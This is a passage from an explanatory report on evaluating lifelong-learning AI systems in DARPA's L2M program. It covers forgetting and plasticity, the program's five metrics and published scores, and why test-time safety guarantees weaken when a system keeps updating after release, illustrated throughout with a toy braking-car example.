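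SRI used a statistical test called WATCH to decide when its agent should sleep. The original system slept after a fixed number of interactions, which wasted time and could put too much weight on memory at the expense of learning. WATCH measures the Wasserstein distance between a recent batch of observations and earlier ones, which is roughly the average distance the points of one batch must move to match the other. If a car's last three grip readings were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 and the three before them were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, the distance would be about 0.43. The system sleeps when the distance exceeds a threshold, which adjusts to the data it has seen.

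Baker and colleagues reported one comparison in which change detection removed most of the forgetting, but the standard error on the better score was nearly as large as the gain. Sur and colleagues found a smaller improvement, along with slightly lower performance relative to single-task experts.

WATCH doesn't need to be given task boundaries, but it can only detect changes in what it measures, which in SRI's system was the picture on the screen. If the right action changes while the picture stays the same, WATCH misses the change. Sur and colleagues suggested applying it to the agent's rewards as well, which would catch some of these cases, though only after the agent had begun to fail. Gradual changes, such as tire wear, may be even harder to detect, because a threshold that keeps adjusting could adjust to them.

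### Loss of plasticity

A system can keep its old skills and still become less able to learn new ones after long training. This decline is called loss of plasticity, and it can happen to a network with no protection against forgetting.

One cause can be shown by hand with the toy model. Many networks pass each weighted sum through a rule that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the toy model has this rule and an earlier task has left its weights at (−1, 0). For the input (1, 0), the sum is −1 and the output is 0. If the correct output is 1, the model is wrong, but a small change in either weight still leaves the output at 0. Training changes the weights only when a small change would reduce the error, so it leaves them where they are. A network can spare one unit stuck at 0, but if more get stuck with every task, less and less of the network can learn. Resetting their weights to random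 values would let them learn again, but could also disturb tasks that relied on those units outputting 0.

Protecting earlier tasks can itself make a system harder to change. If each earlier task acts on a network weight like a spring of strength 1, all anchored at the same value, and a new task pulls on the weight with strength 1, the weight moves half of the way to where the new task needs it after one earlier task, but only a tenth of the way after nine. LPG-FTW has a similar property. Mendez and colleagues proved that the largest change a new task can make to the library is inversely proportional to the number of tasks so far. This is desirable in a world that stays the same, but a car whose tires, roads and traffic keep changing needs a library that can still change.

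The L2M evaluators ran into a related problem with Baker and colleagues' measure of how quickly a system recovers when an old task returns. They had assumed that performance might drop but would recover, but some systems never recovered sufficiently, and the evaluators gave up the measure. They compared this to a 2022 finding by Nikishin and colleagues that a deep reinforcement learning system's earliest experiences can have a lasting effect on its final performance. These failures are only indirect evidence of lost plasticity, since the scores were so noisy that the evaluators often couldn't tell whether a system had recovered, and a system may fail to regain an old skill for other reasons.

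### Limits on learning without forgetting

No algorithm can avoid forgetting when two tasks require opposite answers to the same inputs and it has no way to tell which task is current. The toy car on snow is in this position if it can't sense the road. Raghavan and colleagues built two such tasks, with the "yes" and "no" labels swapped. Any single classifier that gets a share p of the answers right on one task gets 1 − p right on the other, so it averages exactly one half. Their eigentask model scored above 0.7 by splitting the data between two skills. Since the inputs are the same in both tasks, the improvement must have come from some other information about which task was current.

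A network can also run out of capacity for compatible tasks. In the toy model, only the weights (1, −1) solve both A and B. A third task with input (0, 1) and target 1 needs w2 to be 1, so no setting satisfies all three. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected EWC to work because large networks have many settings that perform equally well, so one that suits a new task probably lies close to the old one. Mendez and colleagues replied that this surplus is finite, and that a single shared model may reach capacity after fairly few tasks. In their robot-arm experiments the single-model methods seemed to do so, but giving EWC a larger network barely helped, so capacity may not have been the only problem. A system could add capacity with every task, but L2M required its systems to work with limited memory.

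Nobody can yet say in general which sequences of tasks a given system can learn, and Baker and colleagues note that theory on this question is still developing. Finding out by experiment could be too expensive without results from other methods on the same sequence. When a system does badly, its makers may not know whether the algorithm is poor or the sequence is impossible to learn.

### How well the methods work now

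EWC is still used as a reference point almost a decade after it appeared. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original study under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, using digits with shuffled pixels and rotated digits. They confirmed its finding that a network trained with EWC forgets much less than an unprotected one but learns new tasks slightly less efficiently. Both tests keep all ten digits in every task, however, so they don't show whether EWC does any better on the split digits, where Raghavan and colleagues found it useless.

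Large language models forget for the same reason as the toy model. Developers train them in stages, first on a large body of text and then on narrower material, and each stage can overwrite what the model learned earlier, including safe behavior. The usual countermeasures belong to the families above. Developers can use replay, mixing earlier material into the new training, if they still have suitable material. They can also freeze the main weights and train a small add-on for each purpose. Switching off the add-on restores the original model, but while it is on, the old behavior can change as much as if the main weights had changed. EWC is awkward at this scale because it would require storing 210 billion numbers for a model with 70 billion weights.

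Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and store new information in documents that the model reads as needed. Nothing in the weights is lost, as in the car with fixed parameters and a changing memory. But the model has to find the right document, just as LPG-FTW depends on the right label.

Success at limiting a small network's forgetting across five pairs of digits is weak evidence about how much a language model with billions of weights will forget in months of use. Failure on the digits is more useful to a developer because it identifies a kind of task on which a method can break down completely.

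### Why an average is not a guarantee

Researchers usually report forgetting as an average over tasks. Suppose a car drives on ten kinds of road, and after a winter of learning its score rises by 2 points on nine of them and falls by 18 on dry asphalt, for an average change of zero. Baker and colleagues treated zero as the dividing line between retention and forgetting, so this car would count as having forgotten nothing. An average is reasonable for their purpose, which was to compare very different systems, but a passenger on dry asphalt needs to know how the car's score changed on that surface.

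Averages over lifetimes hide just as much about individual runs. In one set of 33 lifetimes, HRL's driving system had an average retention score close to zero, with a standard deviation more than twenty times that average. The system forgot a good deal in some runs and improved in others. A buyer gets one car with one history, and the average doesn't show whether that car will forget or improve.

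The methods offer no firmer guarantee. EWC penalizes changes to important weights, but a new task can still change them if its effect on training outweighs the penalty, whereas a hard range on θ rejects every value outside it. Mendez and colleagues proved a theorem about LPG-FTW, but it concerns the library's long-run average performance across tasks in an unchanging environment. Replay retrains the system on examples it kept or can generate, which may not include a rare emergency.

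Before accepting a car that keeps learning, a certifier would want to know the most its braking on dry asphalt could deteriorate after any sequence of roads it might drive on, but none of these methods provides that figure.

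## How the program measured lifelong learning and what its systems scored

The L2M evaluators had to track the progress of five groups whose systems searched houses, flew a drone, drove cars and motorcycles, explored a game world and played StarCraft II. They needed scores that meant roughly the same thing in all five settings, and they weren't looking for a worst case. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method, which working groups of evaluators, DARPA's advisers and the teams themselves agreed on over the course of the program. That was a sensible way to run research, but a certifier would be wary of letting applicants help design the test.

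### A lifetime, block by block

The method's smallest unit is a learning experience, the smallest amount of practice a system can learn from. For the toy car, it would be one stop. New and colleagues give one complete trip in a driving simulator and one batch of 16 images as examples. A learning block is a sequence of learning experiences and may contain from a thousand to millions of them.

Evaluation blocks come between the learning blocks. In these, the evaluators switch off the system's learning and test it on its tasks, including tasks it hasn't learned yet. The scores are therefore for a frozen copy of the system. In the toy car's case, θ would stay fixed during each test.

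A lifetime is one complete run through a sequence of blocks, and the evaluators used two main patterns. In a condensed scenario, each variant of each task gets a single block, long enough for the system to master it. In a dispersed scenario, each variant appears three times, in blocks about a third as long, with a new random order each time. HRL's driving system had six variants to learn, so a condensed lifetime had six learning blocks and a dispersed one had 18. Winter driving in Duluth is closer to the dispersed scenario, because snow and dry asphalt alternate for months.

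Chance affects learning, so an evaluator can conclude little from a single lifetime, meaning one system's run through a scenario. New and colleagues suggest copying the system in its factory state and running each copy through the scenario separately. Baker and colleagues calculated that an evaluation needs at least 11 lifetimes to detect an error of one standard deviation in a metric's average, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 10 percent risk of a miss. They thought 11 was probably too low.

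A few dozen lifetimes cover only a small fraction of the possible orders. Six variants can be ordered in 720 ways, and three rounds, each in a different order, can be arranged in more than 370 million ways. HRL ran 33 condensed lifetimes and 30 dispersed ones, with the variants in random order. The University of Pennsylvania group ran all its experiments on a fixed sequence of tasks, so its scores don't measure performance on other orders.

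### The five metrics

Suppose the toy car goes through a condensed lifetime with three tasks: driving on dry asphalt, snow and wet leaves. The evaluators score it from 1 to 101 on all three tasks before it starts and again after each learning block.

| Evaluation block | Dry asphalt | Snow | Wet leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| After learning dry asphalt | 80 | 15 | 20 |
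| After learning snow | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| After learning wet leaves | 70 | 55 | 75 |

Each of the five metrics reduces a whole lifetime to one number. A value above the threshold counts as evidence of lifelong learning.

| Metric | Calculation | Threshold | Toy car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance (PM) | Later score minus the score right after the task's latest learning block, averaged | 0 | −15 |
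| Forward transfer (FT) | Score on a task not yet learned, after learning another task ÷ before learning it | 1 | 1.5 |
| Backward transfer (BT) | Score on a task already learned, after learning another task ÷ before learning it | 1 | 0.90 |
| Relative performance (RP) | Total score while learning a task ÷ a single-task expert's total over the same amount of experience | 1 | 1.1 |
| Sample efficiency (SE) | (System's best score ÷ expert's best) × (expert's experience to reach its best ÷ system's) | 1 | 1.8 |

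PM measures how the car's score on a task changes after it learns that task. Its score on dry asphalt was 80 right after learning, then 60 and 70 in later tests, for changes of −20 and −10. Its score on snow fell from 70 to 55, a change of −15. The average change is −15, and a negative value counts as forgetting. The car learned wet leaves last, so there is no later score to compare.

For FT, learning dry asphalt raised the untrained snow score from 10 to 15, a ratio of 1.5, and the wet-leaves score from 10 to 20, a ratio of 2. Learning snow then left the wet-leaves score unchanged, a ratio of 1. For BT, the ratios are 60/80, 70/60 and 55/70, which average 0.90. The middle ratio is above 1 because learning wet leaves restored part of the car's lost skill on dry asphalt. PM still records a loss there because it compares every later score with the car's earlier score of 80.

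The last two metrics compare the car with a single-task expert, and the table gives them for snow only. If the car averaged 44 over its snow practice and an expert with the same practice averaged 40, RP is 44/40, or 1.1. If the car peaked at 72 after 400 stops and the expert at 80 after 800, SE is (72/80) × (800/400), or 1.8. *L2Explorer* (Johnson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes SE as the experience a system needs to reach its best performance, relative to an expert. The formula also counts how good that best performance is, but faster learning can outweigh a lower peak, so the toy car passes this metric comfortably even though it never brakes as well as the expert.

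New and colleagues originally defined the two transfer metrics as a contrast, (a − b)/(a + b), because a ratio is undefined when the earlier score is zero. The threshold for a contrast is 0, and the car's ratio of 1.5 on snow becomes a contrast of 0.2. Baker and colleagues reported ratios, which are easier to read, so the transfer scores below are ratios.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they set the thresholds at perfection because they had no better upper limit to measure against. A system falls below a threshold if it shows any forgetting or interference, or performs worse than an expert.

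### What a point is worth

The five environments produce scores in quite different units, such as classification accuracy, resources collected or total reward. New and colleagues recommend a procedure for putting them on one scale, and Baker and colleagues recommend it too:

1. Smooth each learning curve by averaging over a window of up to 100 learning experiences.
2. For each task variant, collect the scores of the system and its single-task experts, and find the 10th and 90th percentiles.
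3. Move any score outside those two limits to the nearer limit.
4. Stretch the result to run from 1 to 101.

A PM of −10 therefore means a loss of a tenth of the distance between a poor performance and a good one. Those two levels depend on the system and the task, so a loss of 10 points in CARLA and a loss of 10 in StarCraft II needn't be equally serious. A score of 101 doesn't mean perfect performance, either. If a car always stops far past the line, the best tenth of its stops will still score 101 unless its expert does better.

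Step 3 matters most to anyone who has to approve such a system, because it gives all the scores in the worst tenth the same value. If the toy car overruns the line by one meter on one stop and by 20 meters on another, and both stops fall in the worst tenth, they count equally. The evaluators had good reason to do this, because a few extreme scores can distort an average, but a safety case is largely about those worst stops.

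The scale also explains some very high forward-transfer (FT) scores. A system that goes from 1 to 11 on a task it has not yet trained on has an FT of 11, while one that goes from 40 to 60 gains twice as many points but has an FT of 1.5. New and colleagues warn that FT depends heavily on the starting score.

### The scores

Baker and colleagues reported 18 configurations, including early versions of systems and versions with a component removed or weakened. The table shows 11 of them. It gives PM as an average and standard deviation across lifetimes, and the other metrics as averages. The last column shows the results of one-sided tests at the 5 percent level in each direction, based on their published t values.

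| System and test | PM | FT | BT | RP | SE | PM compared with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn, object search, month 12 | −60.1 ± 21.5 | 0.89 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.66 | Below |
| Penn, object search, month 15 | −14.0 ± 20.5 | 1.95 | 1.19 | 0.75 | 1.88 | Below |
| Penn, object search, month 18 | 4.4 ± 11.3 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 | Undecided |
| Penn, object classification | −0.44 ± 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.94 | 1.61 | Below |
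| Teledyne, drone | 0.56 ± 0.98 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 | Above |
| HRL, driving, condensed | −0.24 ± 5.73 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 | Undecided |
| HRL, driving, dispersed | −2.21 ± 3.16 | 10.71 | 1.10 | 1.85 | 6.25 | Below |
| Argonne, L2Explorer | −4 ± 11 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Undecided |
| Argonne, Roundworld | 15 ± 10 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 5 | 5.8 | Above |
| SRI, StarCraft II, condensed, month 18 | −3.05 ± 1.76 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 16.18 | Below |
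| SRI, StarCraft II, alternating, month 18 | −6.13 ± 7.31 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 5.89 | Below |

Penn's group changed algorithms after the first of its three object-search rows, so the rows don't show steady progress by one system. In month 12 the group was testing whether an extra reward that the system learned to generate for itself would help it reuse knowledge. That system lost about 60 points of a 100-point range. The group then switched to LPG-FTW and tuned for PM before month 18. The rise in PM from −60.1 to −14.0 therefore reflects a change of method, and the rise from −14.0 to 4.4 partly reflects tuning to the metric that the evaluators then reported. RP stayed below 1 throughout, so a single-task expert with the same practice always did better.

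Teledyne's drone and Argonne's system in Roundworld passed all five metrics, but their tests may have been easier. Teledyne's system had to recognize two or three classes each of emergency vehicles and traffic equipment, and it could use large pretrained image networks. Argonne built Roundworld for its own use as a simplified version of the L2Explorer world. When it ran the same algorithm in L2Explorer, average PM fell from 15 to −4.

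SRI's StarCraft II agents had a PM below zero in all six of their configurations. Their high SE scores deserve some suspicion because SE depends on finding the point where a learning curve peaks, and a noisy curve can peak early by luck. HRL's condensed SE of 10.02 had a standard deviation of 13.88. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a system has finished learning a task, and they considered RP their most robust measure.

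### Counting the passes

The preprint of the paper, which Baker and colleagues also published in *Neural Networks*, gives two totals for the number of thresholds met, 45 of 85 and 52 of 90, and doesn't explain the difference. Eighteen configurations with five metrics each make 90. If a pass means a score significantly above the threshold at the 5 percent level, the published t values and p-values give 49 of 90. Leaving out any one of HRL's three configurations, each of which passed four metrics, gives 45 of 85.

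The test checked whether a score was above its threshold, so a score well below should have a p-value close to 1. In 11 of Penn's results, however, the score is below the threshold and the p-value is small. For example, the month-12 PM of −60.1 has a p-value of 0.00565. The average, spread and t value together imply that the group ran four lifetimes, and with four lifetimes 0.00565 is the probability of a result that far below zero. These p-values appear to test whether the score was below the threshold, so they are evidence of failure. Counting every small p-value as a pass would give an incorrect total of 60.

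Of the 49 passes, 3 were for PM, 13 for FT, 9 for BT, 10 for RP and 14 for SE. Baker and colleagues found the gap between PM and FT unsurprising, because PM represents stability and FT represents plasticity, and a system tends to gain one at the expense of the other. But the correlation between PM and FT in their data was only 0.06, which gives that explanation little support. A simpler reason may be that the PM threshold is harder to pass. Any improvement on an untrained task is enough for FT. To pass PM, a system has to do better on a task than it did right after practicing it, without practicing it again.

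Retention traded off against speed of learning, with a weak negative correlation of −0.25 between PM and SE. The clearest example comes from Penn's image classifiers. One design forgot almost nothing, with a PM of −0.44 and an SE of 1.61. The other learned faster, with an SE of 3.40, but had a PM of −20.81. The group chose to develop the first design. Teledyne saw a similar trade-off between retention and transfer. When it removed a component that consolidates memories, PM rose from 0.56 to 1.68 and FT fell from 11.69 to 10.47.

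HRL's system learned more slowly when HRL cut the stiffness of the system's weight penalty to a tenth. Across 15 matched lifetimes in the dispersed scenario, PM rose from −2.73 to 0.26 and RP from 1.57 to 2.07, while SE fell from 7.07 to 3.23. The changes in RP and SE were statistically significant (p = 0.022 and p = 0.0026), but the change in PM was not (p = 0.055). A driver might notice the drop in SE as more bad stops on each new kind of road before the car learns to handle it.

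### Reading the retention scores

Performance maintenance (PM) passed its threshold in 3 of 18 configurations. Missing the threshold does not necessarily mean that a system forgot. A system with perfect memory that never improves without practice has a true PM of exactly zero, so a test for PM above zero would fail it 19 times in 20. Based on the published t values, PM was clearly below zero in 11 of the other 15 configurations and too close to call in 4.

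A system could count as "clearly below" with only a small loss if its scores varied little. Penn's stable image classifier is one of the 11 for this reason, with an average loss of 0.44 points. Argonne's L2Explorer system lost 4 points on average but counts as undecided because its scores varied so much. For many uses, a buyer would prefer the classifier's small, certain loss.

In HRL's condensed result, PM averaged −0.24 over 33 lifetimes, with a standard deviation of 5.73, so the standard error is 5.73/√33, or about 1 point. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true average loss is at most about 1.9 points, with one-sided confidence of 95 percent. That is good retention by the standards of the field. The first Penn system's results do not rule out a loss thirty times that size.

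The same figures are worse for someone who depends on a single lifetime, because under the same assumption about one lifetime in twenty would lose 10 points or more. The PM for a lifetime is also an average over task variants. In a condensed lifetime with six variants, the last one has no later test, so only five count toward the average. A PM of −10 could mean that all five lost 10 points, or that four lost nothing and one lost 50. Baker and colleagues report only averages and standard deviations, so their tables don't show how bad the worst lifetime of HRL's system was or which variant it forgot.

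Assuming a normal distribution is also a convenience. Baker and colleagues call it a strong assumption, and for skewed data they recommend a cruder method, counting how many lifetimes passed the threshold. A certifier would care most about the lower tail, but with 33 lifetimes, only one or two fall in the worst 5%.

### The recovery measure

The evaluators abandoned performance recovery, the metric that would have been most useful to an operator. When the toy car returns to dry asphalt after a winter on snow, its owner wants to know how many bad stops it will make before it regains its old skill. New and colleagues measured recovery time, the number of learning experiences a system needed to return to its previous level on a task. They fitted a line through the recovery times from successive blocks and reversed the sign of its slope. If the car needed 40 stops the first time, 30 the second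 and 20 the third, the slope would be −10 and the score 10, meaning that the car is recovering faster each time.

When a system doesn't recover, New and colleagues set its recovery time to the length of the block plus one, so the penalty depends on how long the evaluators made the block. Suppose that the car recovers in 40 stops, then in 30, and then fails to recover in a block of 100 stops, so its third recovery time is 101. New and colleagues recommend taking the median of the slopes between pairs of points, which here are −10, 71 and 30.5. The score is that median with its sign reversed, or −30.5. If the third block had been 200 stops long, the score would have been −80.5.

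Noisy scores also made each recovery time uncertain, and fitting a line through several of these times adds to the error. New and colleagues reported that the measure had high variance and limited usefulness, and Baker and colleagues now advise against metrics that calculate one estimate from others. They considered a statistical test that handles such variation better, but it required too much computing time. They hoped to reformulate the measure later.

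### Scores that belong to the sequence

Argonne tested one algorithm in two environments, and its PM scores differed by 19 points. Similarity between tasks can also raise a score. Four of SRI's six StarCraft II variants were combat games with the same reward structure, so SRI expected high forward transfer on them even from a learner with no lifelong-learning mechanisms. Every metric depends on both the system and the sequence of tasks, and New and colleagues insist that evaluators report the scenario with the score to prevent unfair comparisons.

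Rivera, Ashcraft and colleagues (2022) argue in *Latent Properties of Lifelong Learning Systems* that existing metrics confound an algorithm's contribution with the structure of its tasks and scenario. They tried to separate the two with a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the learner whose few parameters describe the learner's underlying properties.

Suppose the toy car keeps 90 percent of its score on dry asphalt each time it learns another task. Its score starts at 80 and falls to 72 after one other task, 64.8 after two and 58.3 after three. Its PM is −8 in a lifetime with one other task and about −15 in a lifetime with three. The car is the same in both cases, and a surrogate model with one parameter, a retention rate of 0.9, fits both lifetimes.

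This kind of estimate could be more useful to a certifier than PM, because it could predict the car's score after a sequence that nobody has tested. But the prediction depends on the surrogate having the right form. If the car kept 90 percent of its skill after most tasks but 20 percent after an ice storm, a single rate fitted to ordinary winters would not capture the larger loss after the ice storm. Rivera and colleagues validated the method on synthetic data, where the researchers know the true properties because they set them. Johns Hopkins APL also offers a tool called CLAMP, which identifies a learning agent's capabilities from its performance data.

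### What the evaluators did not measure

None of the five metrics measures whether a system is good enough for a job. PM measures change, so a system that never learned to drive has nothing to forget and can score zero. RP compares a system with an expert that may perform poorly. Baker and colleagues included every lifetime in their results, whether or not the system had learned its tasks. They recommend that future evaluators add a simple performance threshold for each environment.

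Later work on language-model agents, which carry out tasks by issuing text commands, uses a simpler scale that a buyer can understand without knowing about percentiles. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) gives an agent a series of tasks involving databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs, and scores each as 1 for success or 0 for failure. The stated objective is the total score over the whole series, so success on a new task can offset the loss of an old skill. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) still calls assessing long-run learning a key frontier and reports early signs that performance can degrade as a benchmark changes.

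The L2M scores show almost nothing about rare failures, because the evaluators averaged scores over a window, clamped the lowest tenth, and then averaged again over tasks and lifetimes. New and colleagues define "droop" as the drop in performance when a system returns to a task it had learned before, but none of the five metrics includes it. *Design Principles for Lifelong Learning AI Accelerators* (2023) lists evaluation methods that track worst-case performance while a system learns, so the field was at least aware of the gap by then.

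All the reported scores come from simulators. Penn's houses were 3D scans of real ones, and HRL's car and motorcycle handled differently, which makes the tests more realistic than a simple game. But none of these evaluations used a physical vehicle on a real road, where tires wear, cameras get dirty and a crash can't be reset.

The program also left it to the teams to measure memory use and computing time. This is odd, since one of its three conditions for lifelong learning was that a system keep learning with limited memory and time. The evaluators treated RP and SE as evidence on that condition, although neither measures memory or computing time. They did compare computing times, dividing the time each system took per learning experience by the time its single-task version took. For early versions of the groups' algorithms, the ratio ranged from 1.27 to 2.53. Baker and colleagues call the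 measure crude, partly because it includes the time needed to run the simulated world.

### Safety without a metric

Siegelmann's five core capabilities included safety and monitoring, but the three later conditions did not. New and colleagues derived each metric from one of those three conditions, so the program had no metric for whether a system stayed within the limits DARPA had asked for.

"Learn burn" measures the speed of learning after a change, although Pilly's slides described it as a measure of adapting safely. New and colleagues define it as the average slope of the learning curve after a change, divided by the average slope over the whole lifetime. It takes no account of crashes or broken limits, so a car that learned about ice by hitting a wall on each of its first ten tries could have an excellent learn burn if its eleventh try went well. It seems confused even as a measure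 of speed, since New and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as slow learning, although a steeper slope after a change would produce exactly that. The program never used it in an evaluation.

Safety affected the scores indirectly, through the rewards. HRL's system gained reward for progress and speed in its lane and lost reward for collisions, and any collision ended the episode. A crash therefore lowered the car's score, but the car could make up the difference by driving faster on other trips. Reinforcement learning needs some trade-off of this kind to work, whereas a safety limit may not be broken no matter how well the car drives elsewhere.

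Evaluators could have measured the capability DARPA asked for without much new science. They could have counted how often a system's parameters or actions went outside their permitted range and how many bad stops it made before a monitor raised an alarm, and checked whether restoring the factory settings brought back the original behavior. HRL's simulator already detected every collision to end the episode, so the evaluators could have reported, alongside PM, the number of collisions per lifetime and whether collisions became more or less frequent as the system learned.

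## What a passed test guarantees, and why later learning breaks it

If the L2M evaluators had counted collisions and found none, the result would have applied to the frozen copies they tested. A buyer wants to know how the car will behave on the road a year later. Predicting that from the test result requires assumptions that engineers rarely have to state for a machine that stays the same.

### What 3,000 clean stops establish

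Suppose engineers put the toy car through 3,000 independent stops on dry asphalt, at speeds picked at random from ordinary driving up to 50 kilometers per hour. A stop fails if the car overruns the line or starts to brake more than 15 meters before it, and none of the 3,000 fails. A car that fails on average once in 1,000 stops would pass all 3,000 with probability 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. The engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure give a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million would take about three million stops.

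A claim about future behavior that rests on tests or proofs completed before fielding is a test-time guarantee. This one carries over to the road if three premises hold:

- The car on the road is the car that the engineers tested.
- The stops in the test resemble the stops in use.
- The test stops played no part in shaping the car.

The maker of a car that doesn't learn after release can come close to securing all of these premises by freezing the design, sampling test stops from real traffic, and keeping the test data away from the people who tune the car. Learning after release threatens each premise in a different way.

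### The tested version and the fielded one

The toy car whose θ rose to 0.255 over the winter now fails that test on every dry-road stop from above about 28 kilometers per hour, because it brakes too early. The 3,000 clean stops put no upper bound on this rise in the failure rate.

The maker could test every new version, but 3,000 stops per test would be too few. Suppose the car changes θ after each of 40 bad stops in a winter. If all 40 versions failed once in 1,000 stops, each would have a 5 percent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be 87 percent. To keep that chance at 5 percent, the maker would need about 6,700 clean stops per version, or roughly 270,000 for one car over one winter.

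Leaving learning on during the test doesn't help either. The car might change between one stop and the next, so no single version would have made all 3,000 stops, and the car would be training on its own test.

### Inputs that depend on what the system has learned

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) points out that a good score on a test set can make people overconfident, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will look like the data already seen. The maker of a car that doesn't learn after sale can reduce this risk by sampling traffic where it will sell the car. If the car keeps learning, its future mix of inputs depends partly on what it learns, so nobody can sample that mix in advance.

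Most learning systems that act also select their own training data. *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an example, an algorithm called EPIC. It draws a policy from its current distribution over policies, runs that policy on recent tasks, and uses the recorded results to update the distribution. The next policy it draws then produces the next batch of data.

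A loop like this can preserve a mistake. Suppose the toy car raises θ whenever it overruns the line and lowers θ only when it measures good grip, which requires braking close to the limit of its tires. In April it brakes so early that it needs less than a third of the grip that dry asphalt offers. It stops on the line every time but never measures the grip, so it never lowers θ. Ten thousand more stops like these would add no information about the error. A tester who sampled from the car's own log would find nothing wrong with its stopping, because the log contains no braking hard enough to expose the problem.

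### Choosing updates with the same test

If the test were stored on board, the car could retrain itself each night, replay the 3,000 recorded stops with its new θ, and keep the update only if it passed. This safeguard is simple but weaker than it looks, because the car would be using the test results to choose which version to keep.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how much reusing a holdout set can inflate its accuracy estimate. They gave a program 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, which were kept back to estimate accuracy. Each example had 10,000 attributes of random noise and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new examples. The program kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets. It then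 combined 500 of these attributes into a classifier that scored over 63 percent on the holdout set.

The 63 percent can be calculated by hand. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes should pass the filter by chance. On the holdout set, but not on new data, each of these is shifted toward the right label by only about 0.015 of a standard deviation. The 500 shifts add up to about 7.6, against noise with a standard deviation of about 22, which is enough to get 63 percent of the holdout examples right.

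Dwork and colleagues also explain why ordinary statistics fail here. Each test answer gives the designer of the next version some information about the test data. After k pass-or-fail answers, there are 2^k possible sequences of answers, and each could have led to a different next version. The chance that a bad version passes can therefore be up to 2^k times what it would be for a version chosen without the test. For the toy car, that chance starts at 5 percent. After five nights the upper limit is 160 percent, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 100 percent.

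A larger test can make up for this. The table gives the number of clean stops a maker would need in order to approve 40 successive versions with at most a 5 percent chance of approving any whose failure rate exceeds 0.1 percent.

| How the maker tests | Clean stops needed |
|---|---|
| One version, for comparison | 3,000 |
| 40 versions on the same stops, with no result used to design a later version | 6,700 |
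| 40 versions on the same stops, with each pass or fail known before the next update | 31,000 |
| 40 versions, with new stops every time | 270,000 |

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues found the same pattern for ordinary accuracy in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019). To estimate accuracy within one percentage point at 99.99 percent reliability, a developer needs about 46,000 labeled examples for one model and 63,000 for 32 models if the developer doesn't see the results. If the developer learns after each model whether it passed, the 32 models need 156,000. They assume a person can label an example in two seconds, which is reasonable for pictures but not for stops on a test track.

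Large tests that allow no failures also reject good cars. A car that fails once in 10,000 stops is ten times better than the limit requires, but it would get through 31,000 stops without a failure only about 5 percent of the time. The maker could allow a few failures, but the test would then have to be even longer.

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that limits what the analyst learns about the holdout set. If a model scores about the same on the training set and the holdout set, the analyst gets only the training score. If the scores differ by more than a noisy threshold, the analyst gets the holdout score with noise added, and the algorithm deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more scores. On the random labels, it prevented the false 63 percent score. A car could use Thresholdout as its nightly gate, but someone would have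 to supply new stops once the budget ran out.

*A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps*, a 2021 paper on managing machine-learning systems, gives the simpler rule that developers should either run the final test once per test set or have the result completely hidden from them. Neither option suits a self-updating car. The car acts as its own developer, so it couldn't use a hidden result to reject a bad update.

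#### How much reuse hurts in practice

Later work suggests that researchers rarely meet the worst case the theory describes. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes a deliberate attack that raises a model's test score by an amount that grows with √(i/N), where i is the number of models tried and N is the number of test examples. Trying 30 models on 3,000 examples would raise the score by on the order of 10 percentage points. But the same paper reports that a study of Kaggle classification competitions found no significant overfitting of this kind.

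Recht and colleagues got a similar result when they built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), almost every model's accuracy dropped, but the models that did better on the old tests also did better on the new ones. One explanation is that models built for the same benchmark tend to make similar predictions, so trying many of them reveals less about the test set than one would expect from their number.

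*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives the most direct measurement. It trained 36,000 models and compared choosing among 30 settings of the training process by the score on separate validation data with choosing by the score on the test set itself. Choosing by the test set inflated the score, but in 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, both methods gave the same test score in 48 percent of runs, nearly always because they picked the same settings.

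This should reassure people who rank models by average accuracy. It is much less reassuring for a claim about rare failures, because ordinary variation between runs could easily exceed the 0.1 percent that the toy car's maker wants to promise. The number of choices also matters. Fregonara and colleagues chose among 30 settings, while a car that updates every night makes over 300 choices a year. They also tested the extreme case by training models directly on the test data, and those models scored between 98.9 and 100 percent. A car would be close to that case if its stored test stops got into its replay memory.

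### Proofs about particular weights

A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated set, so there are no test data to reuse. An explicit list of conditions replaces the premise that the test data resemble real use. The proof applies to only one set of weights, so the fielded system must still have the same weights as the verified one.

The toy car's dry-road requirement can be proved by hand. From every speed v up to 50 kilometers per hour, the car must start to brake early enough to stop, but never more than 15 meters before the line. Stopping on dry asphalt takes 0.0728 × v² meters, with v in meters per second, so the car always stops in time if θ is at least 0.0728. The largest value of v² is about 193, so the car never brakes too early if θ is at most 0.0777. The factory value of 0.073 satisfies both conditions, which proves the requirement for every speed in the range.

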